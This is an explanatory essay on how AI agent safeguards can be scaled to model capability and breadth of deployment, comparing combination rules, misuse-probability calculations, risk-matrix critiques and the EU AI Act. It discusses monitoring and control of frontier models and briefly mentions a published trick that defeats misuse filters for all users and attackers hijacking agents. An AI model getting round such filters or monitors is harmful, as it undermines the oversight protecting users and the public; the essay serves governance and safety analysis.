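# Scaling AI agent safeguards to both capability and breadth of deployment

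## What does it mean to scale safeguards to capability and to breadth of deployment?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, a program that looks up trains, books a seat, pays for it and moves a conflicting meeting is an agent, while a chatbot that tells someone the train times barely counts as one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which presents a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build in-house, requires an agent to have at least a goal, some way of perceiving its surroundings and some power to change them. In the definition the paper borrows, a fuller agent also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a condition for stopping.

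Agents make mistakes, and people misuse them. To lower these risks, developers, governments and the organisations that deploy agents use safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, limits on which files an agent may open, a rule that a human must approve each payment, monitoring, and vetting of users. Each safeguard takes resources or time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of models in training and testing takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When a human must approve an agent's actions, the agent can work only as fast as that person responds.

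Most schemes are graded into tiers. Each tier has its own set of required safeguards, and a trigger is the condition that moves an agent into a tier. Scaling safeguards means tying the trigger to something that rises with the danger. For the most advanced models, this has mostly been capability, which developers establish through a capability assessment, a test or judgement of what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The other option is to tie the trigger to breadth of deployment, which covers how many people use the agent, what it may do and what depends on the systems it touches.

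### A scheme built on capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can carry out whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

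OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which a model's capability alone triggered safeguards, before it had any customers. Astra, an unreleased model, did well enough in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its stricter security rules, and it monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Eleven days later, on 18 August 2026, it reported that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

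Such frameworks also consider deployment, but in both cases below it affects safeguards only after a model crosses a capability threshold. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment (use only within OpenAI). Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a non-binding plan from October 2024 to fit safeguards to the deployment and its expected users, and to adjust them for vetted partners. Neither approach applies these safeguards to a model below the threshold, even if it has a hundred million users.

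OpenAI's definitions make this almost inevitable. The framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an area only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Small harms that accumulate slowly fall outside it, though OpenAI notes that its other safety work addresses many less severe harms.

### Reach, permissions and criticality

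Breadth of deployment has three parts, and it pays to keep them apart.

Reach is how many people, organisations or running copies a deployment involves. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines it more narrowly as the number of people who directly interact with a model. The study proposes counting users who send more than a set number of requests in, say, a month. It leaves out people who only come across a model's output, because otherwise every internet user would count. This definition suits chat assistants but works less well for agents, since one user can start a thousand copies, and an agent that sends emails or files insurance claims affects people who have never used it.

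Permissions are the data, tools and actions that someone has authorised the agent to use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a scale on permissions. Its "allowed autonomy level" records what an organisation lets an agent do and takes responsibility for, rather than what the agent could technically do.

Criticality is how much harm follows if the systems an agent touches fail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) sorts deployments by criticality because a scheduling assistant and a clinical agent should not have the same safeguards. It puts healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems in the top tier because the harm is irreversible. Code deployment, personnel systems and the management of financial accounts go one tier down because the harm is significant but recoverable. Some of these placements are debatable, since a bad software update can take down a hospital.

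Reach, permissions and the severity of a failure can vary separately. A recipe assistant that can read and add to shopping lists on ten million phones has enormous reach but hardly any permissions, and when it fails, someone buys the wrong food. A family's personal agent with the passwords to their bank account, email and calendar has very wide permissions but tiny reach, so a failure harms the family and few others. An agent on a hospital ward might only read patients' notes and summarise them for the night doctor. It can't change anything and only a handful of staff use it, yet if it misses an allergy, someone could die. All of these agents could run on the same model, and they would then get the same score in an assessment of the model's ability.

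Liu and colleagues score many of these things separately, on twelve dimensions marked from 1 to 3. These include action authority (from read-only access to full transactions), data sensitivity and "blast radius" (from a single user to a whole enterprise or the public). They use "system reach" to mean the range of systems an agent can access, so it belongs with permissions; blast radius is closer to reach in the sense used above. None of the twelve dimensions measures how capable the underlying model is, although an extension for coding assistants does assess capabilities, so the scheme's emphasis is nearly the opposite of that in OpenAI's framework.

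### Why ability alone can mislead

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has acknowledged the gap. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, but used alone they may miss how people use a system after release, which can change its effect on society. The Forum makes this last point in a single sentence of a short brief, and it still calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. It leaves open how different thresholds might work together.

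*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold limits that combination directly. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold limits what a model can do and uses capability as a proxy for risk. The proxy is imperfect because risk also depends on factors such as how many malicious people can access the model, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

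A hypothetical example shows how much reach alone can matter. Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake once in every million tasks, and each user gives it twenty tasks a day. A single user would wait about 137 years, on average, for a mistake, while five million users would together see an average of a hundred every day. The agent's capability is the same in both cases. These averages may also understate the risk, because copies that share a flaw can all fail together, which is known as correlated failure. Permissions and criticality mainly affect the other half of risk, the severity of each mistake.

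Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. Using facts about deployment partly avoids this problem, since an organisation can list an agent's permissions or count its users without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

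Scaling safeguards to breadth can also mean relaxing them when a deployment is narrow. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they ask only whether a capability could cause disaster and not how likely that is, since the people who would misuse a model may have no access to it.

Expert opinion leans towards using several measures. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that different types of threshold should use different metrics, including deployment context and autonomy, and that not every threshold needs to be about the model. They did not agree on how to set any of the thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool, and concede that this may have suggested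 to respondents that they were.

In their November 2024 draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues defined intolerable risks of malicious use by capability. By February 2025, after workshops with outside experts, they had come to think that the most likely insidious harm was the cumulative effect of AI systems used in critical domains, such as large-scale discrimination.

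Röttger and colleagues trace some harms to a model's reach, chiefly political, social and cultural bias spread over millions of conversations. These harms come from ordinary use and do not require a highly capable model. They judge that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already. These harms need different remedies from the dangers of advanced capability, since protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce bias in its answers. A reach threshold should therefore trigger its own safeguards, not just more of those that a capability threshold triggers. It is doubtful how far the judgement about catastrophe applies to agents, because Röttger and colleagues had in mind assistants that inform people and expressly set aside models in critical settings such as infrastructure and finance.

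### The objection that user numbers come too late

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues against using user numbers to decide which models regulators should test for dangerous abilities. It focuses on dangers that do not exist yet but may arrive with the next generation of models, such as real help for an amateur who wants to build a bioweapon. Regulators need a cheap way to choose which models to test, because testing every new one would ruin small companies and mostly find nothing. The article defends using training compute for this purpose. It argues that user numbers would work less well because they track a model's performance even less closely than compute does, and because nobody knows them until after release, when it may be too late.

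The article gives no figures for the first point, but it is hard to dispute, since a cheap, modest model inside a popular app can have far more users than the best model in the world. Astra supports the second point, because it had no customers in August 2026.

The objection therefore succeeds for deciding which models to test, but how strongly to protect a given deployment is a separate question. In the article, compute determines which models are tested, and any restrictions depend on the results, including those from tests of how a model affects the people and institutions around it. Koessler and colleagues similarly treat compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards.

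In this second use, the loose link between user numbers and ability is no longer a defect, because a measure that followed ability would add nothing to the capability assessment. Lateness is also less of a problem. Somebody has to give an agent access to the payroll system before it can touch the payroll, so permissions are on record from the first day, and usually criticality is too. Only reach becomes known later, but a developer can cap it at launch and then keep counting users, and Röttger and colleagues believe that most providers already track the monthly numbers. The count can miss users, because one customer who connects to a model through a programming interface may be an app with a million users of its own. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot add safeguards to the copies later, so it has to allow for wide reach in advance.

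Röttger and colleagues warn that a test based on reach would cover more companies with weaker models, could draw attention away from the gravest dangers, and would require regulators to have expertise in both kinds of risk. Low reach also doesn't justify dropping every safeguard. For example, OpenAI's security controls at the High level protect the model against theft, which is a risk however many customers the model has.

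OpenAI seems to be moving partly in this direction. On 18 August 2026, it wrote that it would revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate. The rest of the statement deals with network access, isolation and monitoring, which suggests that the revision concerns the models' permissions more than how widely they are deployed.

A scheme that measures both capability and breadth of deployment needs a combination rule, a formula or table that turns them into one tier. Two cases test any such rule. The first is a highly capable agent with few users, such as a model that can break into well-defended systems and is restricted to a few dozen vetted security researchers. A single theft or betrayal could be enough to cause a disaster. The second is a weaker agent with millions of users, which stays below every capability threshold while its small errors add up.

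## How can two measures be combined into one trigger?

The same capability and breadth scores can put an agent in the strictest tier under one combination rule and leave it out of that tier under another.

An invented example makes the differences visible. Suppose an organisation scores its agents from 1 to 5 on each measure and has one decision to make about each of them: whether it needs the stricter set of safeguards. It has four agents, with capability first in each pair of scores:

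- Agent A (5,1) can break into well-defended systems, and only a few vetted researchers use it.
- Agent B (2,5) is a modest assistant with millions of users.
- Agent C (4,4) is a strong coding agent that many companies have connected to their live systems.
- Agent D (3,3) is middling in both respects.

A and B are the two hard cases. Producing a single breadth score already requires a choice about how to combine reach, permissions and criticality. An agent that summarises notes on one hospital ward might score 1 for reach, 1 for permissions and 5 for criticality, while a recipe assistant on ten million phones might score 5, 1 and 1. If the organisation averages the three scores, both agents get about 2.3 and neither looks worrying. If it takes the highest, both get 5. The rules below therefore apply twice, first to combine the three parts of breadth and then to combine breadth with capability.

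### Either measure, or both

Under an OR rule, a high score on either measure triggers the stricter safeguards. With a cut-off of 4 on each measure, A needs them because of its capability, B because of its breadth, and C because of both. D does not need them.

Liu and colleagues use a rule of this kind for in-house agents. A top score on any of their twelve dimensions, or full autonomy, puts an agent in the highest tier because, they argue, averages hide danger. For example, they give a typical decision-support system, which advises a human who then decides, an average of 1.42 out of 3, just under the 1.5 at which medium risk begins. But they score it 3 for data sensitivity because some of these systems read regulated medical or financial data, and that score alone makes it high risk.

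The rule's designers expect the complaint that it is too restrictive, and answer that flagging risks early helps useful products last. Their examples partly support the complaint. Of seven typical kinds of agent, four fall in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom, and even an autocomplete tool for programmers counts as medium risk. An OR rule also gets stricter with each added measure. If an agent had a 10% chance of a top score on each of twelve independent dimensions, it would have a 72% chance of ending up in the top tier, compared with 19% for two dimensions. An OR rule therefore works best with few measures and high cut-offs.

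An AND rule requires high scores on both measures, so it catches only C and can't be the main trigger because it misses A and B. A developer can also evade it easily by keeping just one measure below the threshold. An AND rule is still useful when a harm requires two conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reserves its firmest requirement for harms that are both irreversible and large enough to exceed the risk an institution is willing to bear.

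A law can also leave how to combine the two measures to judgement. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists capability and user numbers among the criteria for designating a model.

### Multiplying and adding

Multiplying the measures is appealing because people commonly calculate risk as likelihood times severity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), a method for companies that buy AI services, multiplies four scores: criticality, autonomy, permissions and "impact radius", the most harm that one incident could plausibly do. Despite the title, none of the four measures the underlying model's capability, though autonomy comes closest. In one example, an agent that can change access policies in a company's live systems scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The product is 54, though the document prints it as 48. A buyer can easily see how much each safeguard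 lowers the total. If a human must approve the agent's changes, autonomy drops from 2 to 1 and the total halves to 27.

For the four invented agents, the products are 5 for A, 10 for B, 16 for C and 9 for D. With a cut-off of 12, only C needs the stricter safeguards. Lowering the cut-off doesn't fix the rule, because a cut-off low enough to catch A, which is 5, would also catch D. Multiplication favours balanced scores. When two scores have a fixed total, their product is largest if they are equal, which is why D at (3,3) has a higher product than A at (5,1). And since no score can exceed 5, a product of 12 requires both scores to be at least 3. This implicit AND condition is a poor fit for the hard cases, which by definition are high on one measure and low on the other.

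Adding the two scores has the opposite problem. The sums are 6 for A, 7 for B, 8 for C and 6 for D, so a cut-off of 6 catches all four and a cut-off of 7 misses A. No cut-off can separate A from D, because extra points on one measure make up for missing points on the other.

A plain sum can also go wrong when one of its parts has no upper limit. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score 17 simulated agents at a financial institution. One of them indexes logs and documents through 60 read-only tools. It could do little damage, and a human approves everything it does. Yet if each tool adds half a point to the product of impact and autonomy, the indexer scores 2 + 30 = 32, which is more than the 29 of an agent that values collateral. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore cap the tool score at 20 and blend the two parts:

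risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The indexer now scores 9.2, well inside the lowest of three tiers, which ends at 15.2. Tools can add at most 8 points, so they can never move an otherwise harmless agent out of that tier, but they can move a borderline agent into a higher one. The agent that reports the institution's capital would score 24 without its tools and scores 29 with them, just above the top tier's threshold of 28.5.

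The multiplication in this formula still has its old weakness, which is that a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another. An agent with an impact of 9 out of 10 whose every action needs approval can score at most 13.4, whatever tools it has, so it stays in the lowest tier. That is reasonable only as long as the person approving the actions reads them.

### Tables and floors

A lookup table combines the two scores without arithmetic. The designers draw a grid of 25 squares, one for each pair of scores, and write a tier in each. They can put A, B and C in the strict tier, leave D out, and decide each borderline pair individually. Europe's drone regulators grade flights with such a table, while bank regulators prefer a weighted score.

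A table can reproduce any OR, AND, product or sum rule, so it can sort agents at least as well as any of them. However, someone has to fill in and justify every square, and the number of squares grows quickly. Scoring capability, reach, permissions and criticality separately, with five levels each, takes 625 squares. It is useful to check that an agent's tier never falls when one of its scores rises.

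The remaining option is a floor rule, in which capability sets a minimum tier and breadth can raise an agent above it but never below it. Suppose an agent's starting tier equals its capability score, a breadth score of 4 adds one tier, a breadth score of 5 adds two, and the highest tier is 5. A stays in tier 5 however few people use it, B rises from tier 2 to 4, C rises from 4 to 5, and D stays in 3. If the stricter safeguards begin at tier 4, the floor rule applies them to the same three agents as OR. But it is more lenient with very weak agents. A recipe assistant with a capability score of 1 and a breadth score of 5 reaches only tier 3, whereas OR would put it under the stricter safeguards.

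The last column of this table shows how many of the 25 possible pairs of scores each rule would send to the stricter safeguards.

| Rule | A (5,1) | B (2,5) | C (4,4) | D (3,3) | Pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, cut-off 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | 16 |
| AND, cut-off 4 | no | no | yes | no | 4 |
| Product of at least 12 | no | no | yes | no | 8 |
| Sum of at least 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 15 |
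| Floor, tier 4 or above | yes | yes | yes | no | 13 |
| Lookup table | designer decides | designer decides | designer decides | designer decides | any |

The drawback of a floor is that keeping a deployment narrow does not loosen the required safeguards. If the developer cuts the number of A's users from two hundred to twenty, A's tier stays the same.

OWASP, a software-security foundation, uses a rule of roughly this shape in its 2026 scoring system for agents. Its floor is the technical severity of a security flaw, from 0 to 10, so it measures something other than the agent's ability. Ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, then add an uplift:

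uplift = (10 − severity) × (feature total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The feature total runs from 0 to 10, and the threat multiplier is normally 0.97. The uplift is a share of the distance between the flaw's score and 10, so a score that is already high can rise only a little. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw of 9.4 in an agent with a feature total of 9 rises to 9.9. A flaw of 2.1, which would be minor in ordinary software, can reach 7.1 and count as high risk. A formula like this would suit an agent like B because it gives deployment the most weight where the floor is lowest.

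OWASP then multiplies the whole result by 0.67 if strong mitigations are in place. That would lower the 9.9 to 6.6, which is medium risk and well below the supposed floor of 9.4. A designer who wants a true minimum should apply the discount only to the uplift.

### How reach changes the chance of misuse

Scores from 1 to 5 say little about how much more dangerous wide reach is. For misuse, a short calculation gives a better idea. Let q be the chance that any one user sets out to do serious harm with the agent and succeeds. The chance that this user does no such harm is 1 − q. If all N users have the same q and act independently of one another, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

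1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is 0.02% (one in 5,000) with 200 users and 99.995% with ten million. Adding more users beyond that barely changes the probability, so the expected number of successes, N × q, is more informative. It rises from 0.0002 with 200 users to 10 with ten million.

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and puts the result of the formula at about 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, while the chance of at least one is about 63%.

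Neither figure includes severity. The expected number of successes is 50,000 times higher with ten million users than with 200, so the two deployments carry the same expected harm only if each success among the 200 users does 50,000 times as much damage. That is quite possible, since a billion-dollar disaster does 50,000 times as much damage as a $20,000 fraud.

What N should count depends on the risk. For deliberate misuse, users are a fair unit, since each new person brings another chance of bad intent. For accidents, the unit should be tasks. If 200 researchers each run a thousand copies of an agent, and each copy does fifty tasks a day, the deployment has few users but performs ten million tasks a day.

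When q is small, it is hard to measure before release. If one query in a million produces a harmful response, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding nothing, though ten million queries in use will almost certainly produce some. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and finds that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. This makes it possible to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, which covers the increase from 10,000 to ten million. A developer can therefore take the planned reach into account at launch without waiting for failures in use.

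Vetting lowers q. Suppose one user in 10,000 has bad intentions and one in 100 of those succeeds, so q is the one in a million used so far. A more capable agent raises the success rate. If half of agent A's malicious users would succeed, q is one in 20,000, and 200 unvetted users carry a 1% chance of at least one success. Vetting that keeps out nine in ten malicious applicants cuts this chance to 0.1%. The real gain may be smaller, because malicious users who pass the checks are likely to be more skilled and determined than average, and a thief can avoid the checks by taking over a vetted account.

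The formula fails when users or copies share a flaw, because they are no longer independent. If someone publishes a trick that defeats the misuse filters for everyone, all the malicious users can succeed, where only one in 100 did before. Ten million users then produce about a thousand successes instead of ten.

An extreme case shows how the formula can go wrong for accidents. Suppose ten million copies each fail on one day in a million, but always on the same day. The average is still ten failures a day, even though almost every day has none. The formula would put the daily chance of at least one failure at 99.995%, when it is really one in a million, and it doesn't account for how many copies fail together. For widely deployed agents, that number is often the main concern.

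### What is wrong with risk tables

Multiplying two scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can sort agents badly. The scores are ordinal, so they put agents in order without showing how far apart they are. A 50,000-fold difference in users, for example, becomes at most a fivefold difference in score. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. Multiplying seems natural when the ratings are written as digits, though nobody would try to multiply the word "high" by the word "moderate".

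Replacing the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps their order but changes how the four agents rank by sum. C had the highest sum under the old scores. The new sums are 18 for B, 17 for A, 16 for C and 8 for D, so C is now third, although nothing about the agents has changed. OR and AND give the same answers as before, provided the cut-off moves from 4 to 8, because they depend only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. The change in scores doesn't affect lookup tables either.

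Arithmetic on ranks is easier to defend when each step up the scale multiplies the underlying quantity by roughly the same factor. Krisper describes a hazard analysis from the car industry in which engineers add up ranks for severity, exposure and controllability. The scales are logarithmic, so adding the ranks comes close to multiplying the underlying quantities. Borderline cases are still awkward. A slightly lower rating can move a component from the strictest safety class to the next, which halves the development effort and gives the manufacturer a reason to argue for the lower rating.

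*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of tables that turn frequency and severity ratings into priorities. It shows that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can get the higher rating. Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, but each one-ounce spill is negligible in itself, so the leak that loses five times as much fuel gets the lower priority.

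Tables do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that hazards high on one tend to be low on the other. Cox finds that tables can then lead to worse decisions than chance. Suppose that both measures run from 0 to 1, the table splits each at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard at 0.4 and 0.35 is low on both, so the table rates it low, although the product is 0.14. A hazard at 0.7 and 0.05 is high on one, so the table rates it medium, although the product is only 0.035. The table ranks every pair of low and medium hazards in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

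This is a problem for agent safeguards because capability and breadth are probably negatively correlated too. Developers restrict their strongest models and put cheap ones into popular apps, so many agents resemble A and B. However, Cox's finding applies only in part, because capability is not the same as severity, and breadth is not the same as frequency. A more capable agent can make a misuse attempt both more likely to succeed and more damaging.

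The people who assign the scores also introduce errors. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, lists centring bias, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, among the known defects of risk tables. An assessor with this bias might score A as (4,2) instead of (5,1), and a rule with a cut-off of 5 would then miss the most dangerous agent in the organisation.

Cox concludes that people should use risk tables with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Krisper would rather drop them and estimate real quantities, with ranges and simulations to show the uncertainty. This is hard to do for advanced AI while the estimates remain so unreliable, and an invented probability is no better than an ordinal score, even though it looks more scientific. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a limit on estimated risk may give companies a reason to produce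 low estimates.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, proposes using numbers in fields that allow it, such as cybersecurity, which has a long record of incidents. Other fields would use representative scenarios, with capability alone as a last resort. The memo also proposes adding safety buffers to the tier boundaries, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline system in too low a tier, with larger buffers at higher tiers. In the invented example, a buffer of one point under an OR rule would bring D into the strict tier.

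Much of the critique no longer applies if the trigger uses real quantities for breadth. Thresholds such as "more than a million monthly users" and "can pay out more than $10,000 without approval" need no conversion to a score, and each can enter an OR rule or a table in its own unit. A trigger is also easier to get right than a ranking, since it only has to put each agent on the correct side of a line, not determine whether one agent is worse than another.

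OWASP similarly tells users not to average its scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical. It is also working on decision trees to turn the scores into actions.

We lack evidence that any of these rules leads to better decisions. In 2008, Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk tables improve decisions, though they had been used for decades. The rules for agents are much newer. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested theirs on a simulated inventory, Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative, and OWASP calls its discount of 0.67 provisional. For now, we have to choose between the rules based on their logic, which favours OR, a floor or a carefully filled table over a product or a sum.

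### One tier or separate lists of safeguards

An OR rule puts A and B in the same tier, although the main worry with A is theft or betrayal, and the main worry with B is small errors or a faulty update reaching millions of people at once. If the tier alone determines the safeguards, the strict tier has to require every safeguard that either agent might need. B's developer then has to pay for military-grade protection of a mediocre model, and A's developer has to run large-scale error surveys on a few dozen researchers.

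Several schemes already use more information than a single score or tier. The Cloud Security Alliance tells companies to keep the four separate scores, because two suppliers with the same total can pose different risks. OWASP reports one score, but its advice on what to fix depends on how the score is made up. When the uplift is much larger than the severity of the flaw, it recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, since repairing the flaw would hardly lower the risk. Liu and colleagues also check for factors such as handling personal data or processing payments, which do not change the tier but influence which controls they recommend.

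The alternative is for each measure to trigger its own list of safeguards. For example, a capability score of 4 or more could require strong security for the model's weights, misuse filters and user vetting. A breadth score of 4 or more could require releasing updates gradually, sampling regularly for errors and having a quick way to switch the agent off everywhere. C would get both lists, A only the capability list and B only the breadth list, while D would keep the ordinary safeguards. Caputo and colleagues draw a related distinction between security measures, which protect a model against theft, and deployment measures, which prevent misuse by intervening in how people use it.

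Caputo and colleagues also compare two ways of attaching safeguards to tiers. With a risk budget, a company picks whatever mix of measures brings the estimated risk down to an acceptable level. This approach is flexible and rewards cheaper safeguards, but it needs a common unit of risk, and it would let A's developer skimp on security if better filters appeared to compensate. With mandated safeguards, a regulator prescribes measures for each tier regardless of cost. They think this may be preferable while the science is immature, and they name protection against the theft of weights as a candidate. Separate lists fit mandated safeguards more naturally, because no one has to measure the risks from stolen weights and biased answers in the same unit.

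A single tier is still useful for deciding how senior a manager must approve a deployment and which agents auditors should check first, because a rough overall ranking is enough for those decisions. An organisation could use the highest score to choose the approving manager, then use the separate scores to determine which safeguards that manager must approve.

Separate lists can also leave a gap. C is both capable and widely connected, so an attacker who takes control of it gains a skilled intruder inside many companies at once. Neither list was written for that combination, so an AND rule is useful here as the trigger for a few extra safeguards on top of both lists. A good model for these safeguards is the firm requirement in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, which argues that monitoring and the ability to reverse mistakes cannot be enough when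 a harm is both irreversible and intolerably large. In those cases, the paper requires either that the agent lack the permission altogether or that the irreversible step go through a separate, non-agent system with its own authorisation.

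## Which AI laws and bills use both measures?

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a law that uses both capability and reach to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Most agents run on such a model. All providers of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. According to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse.

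The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Two routes into the stricter tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk tier. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other tests can establish this, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

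Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. The provider can contest the presumption, but it has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It therefore cannot rely on having only a few customers.

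The other way in is a decision by the Commission. It can designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it mostly measures |
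|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size, a proxy for capability |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Proxy for capability |
| (c) Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Proxy for capability |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability, with some overlap with permissions |
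| (f) High impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The annex gives no weights, and the Commission decides on the basis of an overall assessment.

The Act's two numerical thresholds have very different effects. Crossing 10^25 operations puts a model in the stricter tier unless its provider successfully contests the presumption. Reaching 10,000 business users establishes only that the model has a high impact through its reach, which is one of seven criteria, and the model enters the stricter tier only if the Commission decides to designate it. The annex sets no threshold for end-users.

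Under this rule, a model can qualify through either capability or reach. Qualification is close to automatic for capability and discretionary for reach. There is only one extra tier, so all qualifying models have the same legal duties, regardless of which measure they qualify on or by how much.

The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether reach alone is enough. Its definition of systemic risk refers to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which a weaker model by definition lacks. Yet artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, accepts either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to reach. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the broader view, explaining that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software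 around a model that lets it plan and use tools. A provider contesting a designation based on reach would probably start with the narrower definition.

The recital also allows the two measures to be combined more closely, because the thresholds for high-impact capabilities can take account of how a provider will release a model or how many users it may affect. For example, the Commission could keep the compute threshold at 10^25 for most models and lower it to 10^24 for models intended for millions of people. Article 51 still sets one compute threshold for every model.

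### Where agents fit

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the rules for models and for AI systems both apply to agents, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. It calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

However, Article 51 classifies the model, not each agent built with it. If a calendar assistant and an agent that runs a company's payroll use the same model, they share its classification. Annex XIII mentions access to tools in its criterion on benchmarks and evaluations, which suggests that the criterion concerns what the model can do with tools more than what a particular customer has authorised.

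The Act covers criticality in a separate part, on high-risk AI systems. That part lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems need risk management, logs and human oversight, regardless of the underlying model's capability or number of users.

The Act as a whole therefore resembles the separate lists of safeguards described in the previous section. If an agent helps to run a power grid, the provider of its model could have systemic-risk duties, and the provider of the finished system, which may be a different company, could have high-risk duties. Article 51 adds no safeguard for the combination.

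### Has the Commission designated a model for its reach?

Neither the Commission's page on Article 51 nor its answer about agents names a model designated because of its reach, so reports of such designations on unofficial websites deserve caution. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI labs, so it does not seem to have been about a model's reach either.

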